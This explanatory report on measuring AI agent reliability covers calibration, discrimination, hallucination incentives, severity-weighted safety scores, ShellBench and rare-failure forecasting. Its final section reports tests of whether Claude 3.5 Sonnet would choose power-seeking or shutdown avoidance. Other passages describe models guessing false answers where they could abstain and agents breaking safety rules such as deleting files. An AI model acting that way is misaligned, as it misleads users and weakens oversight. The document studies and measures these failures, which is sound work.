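Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank successes above failures. Testers measure it with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

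The Brier score combines the two properties. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ and the result $y_i$, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

$$\text{Brier loss}=\frac1N\sum_i (c_i-y_i)^2$$

Suppose Agents C and D each succeed on 70 of 100 tasks. Agent C reports 70% confidence on every task, while Agent D reports 95% on each task it succeeds on and 30% on each task it fails.

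| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.125 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Brier loss (lower is better) | 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21 | 0.7 × 0.05² + 0.3 × 0.3² = 0.029 |

Agent C is perfectly calibrated but less useful than Agent D. A user with time to check 30 of Agent C's results has no reason to choose one over another, and will find about nine of the 30 failures. A user of Agent D can find all 30 failures by checking the tasks marked 30%. Agent D's numbers are wrong, but a user with some experience of it can correct them by reading 95% as "will succeed" and 30% as "will fail". Agent C's numbers can't be corrected this way because they don't distinguish failures from successes.

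The Brier loss splits into parts that reflect this difference. When every task in a bin has the same confidence,

$$\text{Brier loss}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar c_b-\bar y_b)^2+\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)$$

The first sum is miscalibration, which relabelling can remove, and it accounts for all of Agent D's loss. The second is the uncertainty that remains within each bin, and it accounts for all of Agent C's loss. Rabanser and colleagues use 1 minus the Brier loss as their overall predictability score.

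Calibration still matters to a user who has no record of past results. If an agent assigns 99% confidence to every task it gets right and 98% to every task it gets wrong, its AUROC is 1, but a company that checks only tasks below 90% confidence won't check any of them.

Calibration error also has weaknesses. A perfectly calibrated agent that always gives 70% confidence would have an average measured error of 0.11 in tests of ten tasks, because it would usually succeed on more or fewer than seven. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin, so the result depends on how testers draw the bins. Princeton's methodology page uses ten bins of equal width, while *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) uses ten with roughly equal numbers of tasks. AUROC also depends on how ties are treated. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues gives no credit for ties, so it would score Agent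 C at 0, while the Princeton page counts a tie as half.

### Ways of obtaining a confidence score

The simplest method is to ask the model how confident it is. This needs only the text of the reply, so it works with any commercial model and costs little.

A tester who can see the model's token probabilities has other options. One is to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, though this measures the chance of one exact wording, and a correct answer may have many. Another, known as P(True), asks the model whether its answer is true and takes the probability it gives to the word "True". *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) has the model begin a confidence figure with "0." and reads the probability $P(d)$ of each possible next digit:

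$$c=\sum_{d=0}^{9}P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10}+0.05\right)$$

The digit 8 stands for a confidence between 0.8 and 0.9, so it counts as the midpoint, 0.85. Likewise, the digit 9 counts as 0.95. If the model gives 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 9, its confidence is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.89.

The third approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers agree. It needs no access to token probabilities, but ten samples take about ten times as much computation as one. The tester also needs a way to recognise equivalent answers, such as "1.5" and "3/2". One method, semantic entropy, uses a second language model to group answers by meaning. Agreement is meaningless if the settings make every run identical, and rerunning an agent that changes real accounts may be unsafe. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* therefore uses only information from a single completed run.

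Developers can also train a model to give better confidence estimates. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports that the CalibSFT training method reduced the calibration error of an agreement-based score from 17.6 to 9.7 percentage points on familiar kinds of questions. The error also fell on unfamiliar kinds, from 30.5 to 18.2 points, but the scores remained far from accurate.

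### How well the methods work on recent models

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) compares the confidence of commercial models with their results. The last column of the table gives the Brier loss each model would have if, like Agent C, it always stated its average accuracy as its confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Brier loss | Loss from always stating the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
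| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 (standard) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 | 0.149 | 0.190 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The best models' confidence helped predict when they would fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro's confidence was no better a predictor than a constant 69%, and Flash-Lite's was worse than a constant. Between Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, accuracy rose by only 1.5 points while calibration error halved. A human tester had a lower calibration error than any of the models tested, but the benchmark does not include GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2.

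A model's stated confidence predicts failures better when combined with repeated sampling. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on three sets of mathematics problems. A single statement of confidence gave an average AUROC of 0.69. With the largest number of samples, stated confidence reached 0.82, agreement among answers reached 0.81, and the two together reached 0.90. With the fewest samples, the combination reached 0.85, better than either method alone with the most.

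The best method also depends on what the score is for. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared three methods on GPT-4.1-mini, using 50 graduate-level science questions. Agreement correlated most strongly with correctness (0.31, against 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True)), but stated confidence was better for deciding which answers to withhold. With so few questions, these differences could be due to chance. On 50 difficult mathematics problems, the model gave a readable confidence figure only three times.

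In a comparison by Ou and colleagues, two methods that measure the similarity of every pair of sampled answers ranked highest overall when models answered without written reasoning. The ranking averages seven measures over four small open models, and some of the individual results were poor. For Qwen3-1.7B, one of the two methods had an AUROC of 0.70 on trivia questions, 0.55 on programming and 0.46 on school mathematics, which is slightly worse than chance. The mathematics figure is uncertain because the model solved very few of the problems. On the trivia questions, the scores gave some idea of which answers to doubt, but the calibration error was 50 points, so they didn't show how likely an answer was to be wrong.

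### Confidence before, during and after an agent's work

An agent can estimate its chances before it starts, while it works or after it finishes. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) argues that estimates made in advance matter most when an attempt is costly, although most research has examined confidence after the answer. For estimates made along the way, *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines the target as the chance that the whole task will succeed, given everything that has happened up to step $t$:

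$$c_t\approx P(Y=1\mid h_t)$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the task succeeds and $h_t$ is the history so far. The paper does not evaluate whether the current step is correct, because there are usually many valid ways to complete a long task.

Current agents give poor warning of their own failures. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) studied programming agents built on GPT, Gemini and Claude models, which succeeded on 35%, 22% and 27% of tasks respectively. In 71% of the GPT agent's tasks and 97% of the Claude agent's, confidence fell as the agent worked. But average confidence on tasks that later succeeded stayed within five percentage points of the average on tasks that failed, so the drop did not help distinguish the two.

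Seeing the finished work can make an estimate worse. In one example from the same study, an agent that judged a task in advance estimated a 45% chance of success, while an agent that saw the completed code, which looked plausible but was wrong, estimated 82%. Reviewing the code adversarially produced the best calibration.

Agreement between an agent's runs can mislead in the same way. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested four models on 200 questions and classed 36 as hard because the models' average success rate on them was below 40%. When a model behaved consistently on a hard question, its answer was marked wrong in 52 of 61 cases. This is partly because hard questions were defined as ones the models usually got wrong. The grader was also strict, and only about 70% of the consistent answers it marked wrong were actually incorrect. With a more lenient grader, consistent behaviour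 was associated with accuracy 9 to 16 percentage points higher, even on the hard questions.

Confidence can also fail to predict whether a model will keep its answer when a user disagrees. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to give higher confidence to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, but it was extremely prone to changing its answers when a user contradicted them.

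### Answering only some of the questions

A system can use confidence to decide which tasks to complete and which to hand to a person. Coverage is the share of tasks it completes, and risk is the failure rate among those. Testers draw a risk–coverage curve by ranking the tasks from highest to lowest confidence and calculating the risk at each level of coverage.

Agents C and D are extreme cases, so the table adds a more realistic Agent E. Agent E gives 90% confidence to 50 tasks and completes 45 of them, 60% to 30 tasks and completes 18, and 35% to 20 tasks and completes 7. Like the other agents, it completes 70 of its 100 tasks. It is perfectly calibrated, and its AUROC is 0.77.

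| Coverage | Agent C's risk | Agent E's risk | Agent D's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30% | 10% | 0% |
| 80% | 30% | 21% | 12.5% |
| 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

A company that can tolerate a 10% failure rate could let Agent D handle 78% of the work or Agent E handle 50%, but it could not use Agent C at all. The area under the curve (AURC) summarises the whole range of choices. Lower is better, and Agent C scores 0.30 while Agent D scores 0.05. The Princeton page rescales the area so that a random ranking scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1, which removes the effect of the agent's overall failure rate.

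A system can achieve low risk by answering very little, so a risk figure is hard to interpret without the coverage. Someone also has to handle the tasks the system declines. If the company has nobody to do the 50% of tasks that Agent E declines, those customers don't receive the service.

### Whether tests teach models to guess

Models can say "I don't know", but they often give a false answer instead. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes hallucinations, which it defines as plausible falsehoods, to how developers train and grade models. A fuller version appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

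The first part of the explanation concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for arbitrary facts like birthdays, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong, even if the data contain no errors. The proof assumes that the model gives texts about the same probabilities as they have in the training data. This is also a form of calibration, but of the probabilities of texts rather than the confidence a finished product states.

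Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage this. Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $c$ of being right then scores $c$ points on average, while abstaining scores none. Even a random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but possibly less than for an answer that contained false statements.

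Their remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold $t$, a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. Guessing then beats abstaining when

$$c-(1-c)\frac{t}{1-t}>0,\quad\text{which simplifies to}\quad c>t$$

With a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so a model that is 60% sure gains 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points on average by answering. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and the same guess loses 0.6 points on average. Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers. The new proposal is to tell the model about the penalties and build them into the main benchmarks, since separate tests of hallucination attract less attention.

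The scoring rule can change which of two models ranks higher. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. o4-mini is more accurate, but if each wrong answer loses a point, it scores −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini scores −5. A model that always declined would score 0, higher than both. When the instructions told the models to guess, GPT-5-mini also had the higher accuracy, at 21.8% to 20.2%.

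Kalai and colleagues also tested a safeguard on four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5). Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of questions but lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard. When the question stated a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the safeguard raised every model's score. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points, because they kept answering when they should have abstained.

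The calculation is correct, but researchers dispute how much hallucination it explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) accepts that tests reward guessing and adds other causes, including training on human feedback that rewards confident answers whether or not they are correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses the argument alongside a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can give the correct output for every possible input. Kalai and colleagues note that a model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors if abstaining does not count as an error. The two results are compatible because a model can avoid stating falsehoods even if it cannot answer every question.

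The experiment shows that accuracy penalises a useful safeguard, but it doesn't show that developers have rejected safeguards for this reason. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although its SimpleQA accuracy was lower than o4-mini's, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination has fallen substantially since the early models, while most benchmarks rewarded guessing. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, describes the incentives as only part of the cause of hallucination. Real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a model that follows stated penalties well may still misjudge whether to answer an ordinary request.

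Calibration error is not an adequate measure of hallucination. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### What people expect a model to get wrong

People also judge for themselves which tasks a model can handle. Someone who has seen a model add 50-digit numbers will expect it to add 3,913 and 92. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such expectations were correct for models released between 2020 and 2023.

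Researchers compared 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and practical tasks such as reformatting a schedule. Each question came in 15 wordings. They rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 100, based on how likely people thought an average person would be to fail it. They classed each response as correct, incorrect or avoidant (giving no real answer).

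Human ratings of difficulty predicted the models' errors fairly well on average, but there was almost no level of difficulty at which a user could safely stop checking the answers. The one clear exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on questions up to medium difficulty. No LLaMA model answered 60% of the easiest questions correctly, after the researchers discounted lucky guesses in science. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty.

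The larger models and those trained to follow instructions gave more correct answers, but wrong answers largely replaced avoidant responses. More errors do not necessarily mean that a larger share of answers is wrong. Suppose an old model gives 50 correct answers, 20 wrong ones and 30 avoidant responses, and a new model gives 70, 28 and 2. The new model makes more errors, but about 29% of each model's answers are wrong if avoidant responses are excluded. Many of the early models' avoidant responses were text that made no sense as an answer, rather than careful refusals. Such text is useless, but it at least alerts the user that the model has failed.

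In a second study, Zhou and colleagues asked people to judge whether the models' responses were correct. Participants often accepted wrong answers, even to questions that people recognise as difficult. They caught enough errors for a model to be safe to use only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where checking is simple. Most participants were not experts, so a chemist might catch more errors in chemistry. The researchers also did not know how often people use each prompt wording, and left out models that use tools or extended reasoning.

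### Foresight with newer models

Reasoning models have come closer to having a safe range on some tasks. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (2025) tested them on puzzles about colouring points so that no two connected points match. On a simple set with four points and two colours, error rates were at most 1–2%, and most of the newer models made no errors. On a larger set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed more than 10% of the solvable puzzles when they were worded as mathematics and more than 20% when they were worded as a problem about friends. OpenAI's o3-mini, at high reasoning effort, made no errors with the mathematical wording and two with the wording about friends. The safe range depends on the model and the wording as well as the difficulty.

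How difficult people find a problem predicts model failures better on text problems than on visual problems. *Human-Aligned Bench* (2025) found that models which accept both text and images became less accurate on text problems as the problems became harder for people. On visual problems, their accuracy was roughly the same at every level of difficulty or varied irregularly.

*Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar mismatch on logic problems, but the evidence is weaker. Models solved 86% of one group of problems that only 18% of people solved, a statistically significant difference. They solved 29% of another group that 46% of people solved, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

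People and models also share some mistakes. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) asked both to complete short descriptions of everyday events. After "Ali turns on the stove", both correctly said that the soup gets warmer. When the soup was sitting on the table, both tended to miss that it gets colder. A person who makes the same mistake as the model is unlikely to foresee it or notice it when checking the answer.

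## Severe and rare failures

Some unnoticed mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose Agents F and G tidy a shared drive, and each completes 96 of 100 jobs correctly. Agent F's four failures are misnamed folders. Agent G leaves three jobs unfinished, and in the fourth it deletes documents that nobody has backed up. The agents have the same success rate, and they could also have the same scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, because none of those measures depends on how much harm a failure does.

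### Compliance, severity and risk

Rabanser and colleagues measure harm with two scores. The assessor lists the constraints an agent must respect, such as not exposing personal data or destroying files. A language model then examines each task and records the set of constraints the agent broke, $v_i$. Compliance is the share of the $N$ tasks in which the agent broke none:

$$S_{\text{comp}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb 1[v_i=\emptyset]$$

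Harm severity covers only the tasks with a violation. A violation has a weight of 0.25 if its severity is low, 0.5 if it is medium and 1 if it is high, and each task takes the weight $w_i$ of its worst violation:

$$S_{\text{harm}}=1-\mathbb E[w_i\mid v_i\neq\emptyset]$$

Higher is better for both. Risk is the probability of a violation multiplied by its average weight, and the safety score is 1 minus the risk:

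$$R_{\text{saf}}=1-(1-S_{\text{comp}})(1-S_{\text{harm}})$$

Suppose the assessor rates a misnamed folder as a low-severity violation and a deleted document as a high-severity one, and does not count an unfinished job as a violation.

| | Agent F | Agent G |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 96% | 96% |
| Compliance | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Harm severity score | 0.75 | 0 |
| Risk | 4% × 0.25 = 0.01 | 1% × 1 = 0.01 |
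| Safety score | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The combined score rates the two agents as equally safe, but the separate scores show the difference. The harm score can mislead on its own, however. Suppose an agent commits four low-severity violations and one high-severity violation in 100 tasks. Its violations have an average weight of 0.4, so its harm score is 0.6. If its developers eliminate the four low-severity violations, the harm score falls to 0, even though the agent's risk has halved from 0.02 to 0.01.

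### Who sets the weights

These weights make one lost set of documents as bad as four misnamed folders, and few offices would agree with that. If correcting a folder name costs $2 of someone's time and recreating the documents costs $5,000, Agent F's errors cost an average of 8 cents per job and Agent G's cost $50. A three-level scale also cannot distinguish a deleted memo from a deleted customer database if both are rated high severity.

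A company can weight failures by its own losses, but failures also harm other people. If a support bot reveals a customer's account details, the customer may suffer most of the harm, and a company that considered only its own losses would give this failure too little weight. Zhao allows severity to differ between users and suggests that expert reviewers grade a sample of conversations against written examples of each severity level.

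Researchers also differ on whether severity is part of reliability. Rabanser and colleagues treat safety as a fourth dimension of reliability but leave it out of their overall score, which averages the other three. They argue that an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would still look good on average, so they treat any decline in safety as a breach of a hard constraint. Their safety score has the same weakness because it is also an average, and Agent G scores 0.99 on it.

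Zhao treats safety separately from reliability because a safety case must also examine who is exposed to a hazard and what would limit the damage. Zhao still includes severity in reliability claims through the definition of failure. For example, the claim for the billing bot covers only serious failures.

An office can follow either approach by setting a separate limit for each level of severity. It might accept misnamed folders in 4% of jobs and lost documents in 0.01%. The office then doesn't have to decide how many misnamed folders are as bad as one lost document, but it must find out whether the agent meets the much stricter limit on lost documents.

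### Safety failures in otherwise correct work

An agent can complete a task correctly and still break a rule. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar et al., 2026) measures how often this happens on everyday errands. It tests models in five agent programs, including OpenClaw, which several of the researchers maintain. The 100 tasks reflect patterns in more than 10 million requests to personal assistants. Each starts with a short request and a workspace of emails, receipts, calendars and saved web pages, some out of date or contradictory.

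For 90 of the tasks, a language model checks the result against a list of requirements. The lists contain 340 correctness requirements and 381 safety requirements, such as leaving passwords out of files the agent prepares for other people. A run passes only if it meets every requirement for its task.

The first ShellBench results, published in November, covered 53,100 runs by 12 models (Koc, *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, 2026). Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness requirement, 2,589 (9.9%) broke a safety requirement (EconoTimes, *ShellBench Finds AI Agents Passed Tasks While Breaking Safety Rules*, 2026). A December revision raised the totals to 84,600 runs and 19 models, and 4,560 of the 40,871 correct runs (11.2%) broke a safety requirement. The increase comes from the seven added models, whose rate was about 13.4%, and does not show that the original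 12 became less safe.

Safety failures occurred in 23% of runs where the work was wrong, about twice the rate in runs where it was correct. But nearly a third of the runs with a safety failure were otherwise correct, so a user who checked only whether the work was right would have missed those failures. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Passed every requirement | Safety failures, all runs | Safety failures, otherwise correct runs |
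|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 9.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 16.2% | 14.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 19.9% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 20.6% | 7.9% |

The last column includes only runs that each model got right. GPT-6 Luna got far fewer right than Claude Opus 5.5, probably on easier tasks, so its lower rate does not mean it is safer at the same work.

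The pass rate counts every failed run equally, however serious the failure. In one task, the agent had to choose a restaurant and name the files that supported its choice. It chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 runs, but 518 runs failed only because the answer did not name all the required files. In another task, 340 of 846 runs failed a requirement not to recommend paying a freight bill twice, paying the wrong amount or including the next month's charges.

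The safety label also covers a wide range of failures. The most common in the published breakdown, in 646 of 846 runs, was not making sure that somebody would collect a child from school. An answer could fail by not mentioning the pickup. An agent that produces nothing can also fail a safety requirement. In one of the agent programs, Gemini 4 Carbon failed every requirement in 13.7% of its runs. Koc and colleagues treat this as a sign that it left no finished work. Excluding such runs lowers the model's overall safety failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8%.

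ShellBench therefore measures something close to compliance. Koc and colleagues say they have no principled way to measure harm, and their requirements have no severity levels. The grader's accuracy is also uncertain, since human annotators confirmed only 10 of the 17 safety failures they checked. That sample is too small to correct the totals, because the 95% confidence interval for the confirmed share runs from about 33% to 82%. The tasks are not weighted by how often people request them, so the 11.2% does not estimate how often users would encounter such failures.

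### What a test without failures shows

Severe failures may be so rare that a test contains none. Suppose a company runs $n$ independent test conversations with its billing bot and sees no serious failure. If the true failure probability is $q$, the chance of such a clean test is $(1-q)^n$. The 95% upper bound, $q_U$, is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-q_U)^n=0.05,\qquad q_U=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

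Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean conversations, the company can say with 95% confidence that the bot fails seriously in fewer than about 3% of conversations. It needs 119 clean conversations to show that the rate is below Zhao's example limit of 2.5%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

These are minimum numbers. If one serious failure occurs, the company needs 188 conversations instead of 119 to meet the 2.5% limit. It should choose the test size in advance, because a tester who keeps testing until the result looks good will accept bad systems too often.

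A short test can easily miss a rare failure. Agent G deletes documents in 1% of jobs, so it has a 30% chance of completing 119 jobs without deleting any. A good system can also fail the test. A bot that fails seriously in 0.5% of conversations, a fifth of the allowed rate, has a 45% chance of at least one serious failure in 119 conversations.

Retesting a bot until it passes defeats the purpose of the test. A bot whose true failure rate is exactly 2.5% passes the 119-conversation test about 5% of the time. If the company makes trivial changes after each failed test and retests, the bot has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Zhao notes that continuous monitoring needs rules to account for such repeated decisions.

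### When responses depend on one another

The rule of three assumes that every run is independent. Responses within the same conversation are usually not independent, because an early misunderstanding can spoil many later answers. Zhao warns that 2,000 such responses can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

The loss depends on the number of responses in each conversation, $m$, and the correlation between the results of any two of them, $\rho$. In a conversation of 20 responses with a correlation of 0.2, each response adds its own variance to the total and shares a fifth of that variance with each of the 19 others. The variance is therefore 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8 times what it would be for independent responses. Dividing the sample by this factor, which statisticians call the design effect, gives the effective sample size:

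$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{2{,}000}{4.8}\approx 417$$

If none of the 2,000 responses fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the failure rate if the responses are independent, but 0.72% if correlation between them reduces the effective sample size to 417.

Counting conversations gives the same answer. The 2,000 responses come from 100 conversations of 20 responses each. None of these conversations contained a failure, which puts the upper bound on the share of conversations with a failure at about 3%. If a conversation with a failure contains 4.8 failed responses on average, the upper bound per response is 3% × 4.8/20 = 0.72%. This figure is cautious because failures can be grouped in other ways that have the same correlation but give a smaller upper bound.

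A test with no failures provides no data on how failures cluster, so the company has to estimate the correlation from milder failures or an earlier version of the bot, or else make its claim about whole conversations. Conversations can also depend on one another, as when many concern the same billing error. Zhao would have the company record shared incidents, documents and server conditions so that the analysis can account for them.

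### Failure rates too low to test

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, and separately Littlewood and Strigini, argued that testing alone cannot show that software meets the very low failure rates required in critical systems. Rabanser and colleagues note, for example, that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe. That is about 340,000 years of continuous flight for one aircraft, or 340 years for 1,000 aircraft.

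Bayes' rule leads to a similar limit. If an assessor starts by treating every success rate as equally likely and then sees $n$ successes in a row, the chance that the next $m$ runs will all succeed is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

After 3,000 clean conversations, there is about a 50% chance that the next 3,000 will be clean, and a 0.3% chance that the next million will be. An assessor who starts with more confidence in the system will get higher probabilities, but the increase comes from that starting assumption, not from the test.

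Language models are easier to test than aircraft because a company can run thousands of conversations at once. Showing that a bot fails seriously in fewer than one in a million conversations takes about 3 million conversations without a serious failure, which a large developer could afford to generate. But somebody also has to grade them accurately, the simulated customers have to behave like real ones, and the bot has to stay unchanged long enough for the result to be useful.

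For the lowest rates, an assessor needs other evidence, and Zhao suggests adding evidence from the system's design, containment and monitoring. An office that uses Agent G could replace permanent deletion with a recycle bin that keeps files for 90 days. The agent would still remove the wrong documents in 1% of jobs, but staff could restore them if they noticed in time. Because the recycle bin is a small conventional program, engineers could check it directly instead of running the agent millions of times. This works only for reversible actions. An email containing private information, for example, cannot be recalled once the recipient has read it.

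### Sampling from a less safe model

Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs needed to measure a rare failure. The support-bot example used it by testing difficult conversations more often than they occur in practice, then correcting for the difference. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the technique to a model's responses to a single input to study rare harmful outputs.

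Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a certain request once in 10,000 attempts. A tester who samples 500 responses has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The method instead samples from an unsafe version of the model, which the researchers create by altering the model's internal activations as it runs. The tester then corrects for the difference between the versions. If $P(y)$ is the probability that the original model produces response $y$, $U(y)$ is the probability that the unsafe version does, and $h(y)$ is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

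$$\hat q=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}h(y_i)\,\frac{P(y_i)}{U(y_i)}$$

If the unsafe version responds harmfully 20% of the time, 500 samples will include about 100 harmful responses. Their average weight will be about 1/2,000, which gives an estimate of (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or one in 10,000. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of this size.

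The unsafe version has to fail in similar ways to the original. If the original sometimes reveals private data but the unsafe version almost always produces insults, a sample may contain no example of the more important failure, and the estimate will be too low. Weights can also vary widely because the probabilities multiply over every token. A 200-token response has a weight of about 0.018 if each token is 2% less likely under the original model, and about 0.0003 if each is 4% less likely. A few responses with large weights can determine most of the estimate.

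The tester also needs access to the model's activations and token probabilities, which customers of commercial models usually lack. The result applies to only one input, so it does not show how many of the inputs that users will send are equally dangerous.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest inputs

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to forecast from a small test how dangerous the worst input in a much larger deployment would be. The method starts with each input's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A hundred inputs may all produce harmless responses in a test even though one of them has a 5% chance of producing a harmful response and the others almost none. The highest elicitation probabilities show how close the model came to failing.

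The researchers estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every test input and convert it to a score, $-\ln(-\ln p)$, which rises with $p$. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of inputs that score at least as high. Extending the line gives the level $Q(n)$ that only one input in $n$ should reach. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums and other extremes, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many kinds of distribution. A straight line means that

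$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-\beta}$$

where the constants $C$ and $\beta$ come from the fit. In an invented example, one input in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least $10^{-8}$, and one in 1,000 has at least $10^{-6}$. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor twice more gives exponents of 4.5 and about 3.4, so the worst of 100,000 inputs should have a probability of about $10^{-3.4}$, or one in 2,400.

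The whole deployment can be risky even if no single input is. If responses are independent, the chance of at least one unwanted response to $n$ inputs is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i)$$

For 100,000 inputs that each have a probability of one in 100,000, this is 63%.

The researchers, most of whom worked at Anthropic, used four of the company's models from 2024 in the main experiments. They generated 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

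The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which assumes all the scores follow a normal distribution, was wrong by 2.4 orders. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. If that figure and the 1.7 average describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

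The method did better in a smaller experiment that sampled complete responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The researchers also forecast whether some of 100,000 sets of instructions, each making Claude 3.5 Sonnet an assistant for a particular job, would lead it to choose actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Across all questions, the average error was 5 percentage points, against 12 for the simpler method. The errors were larger and closer together, at 14 and 18 points, when no test instructions had made the unwanted choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The questions were multiple choice, so the answers may not match what the model would do as an agent.

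A forecast from this method depends on the test inputs coming from the same distribution as those in use, which is unlikely if attackers adapt to the model or users find new uses for it. It also depends on the ten riskiest test inputs already showing the shape of the extreme tail. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to billions of inputs, but their experiments covered only deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test.

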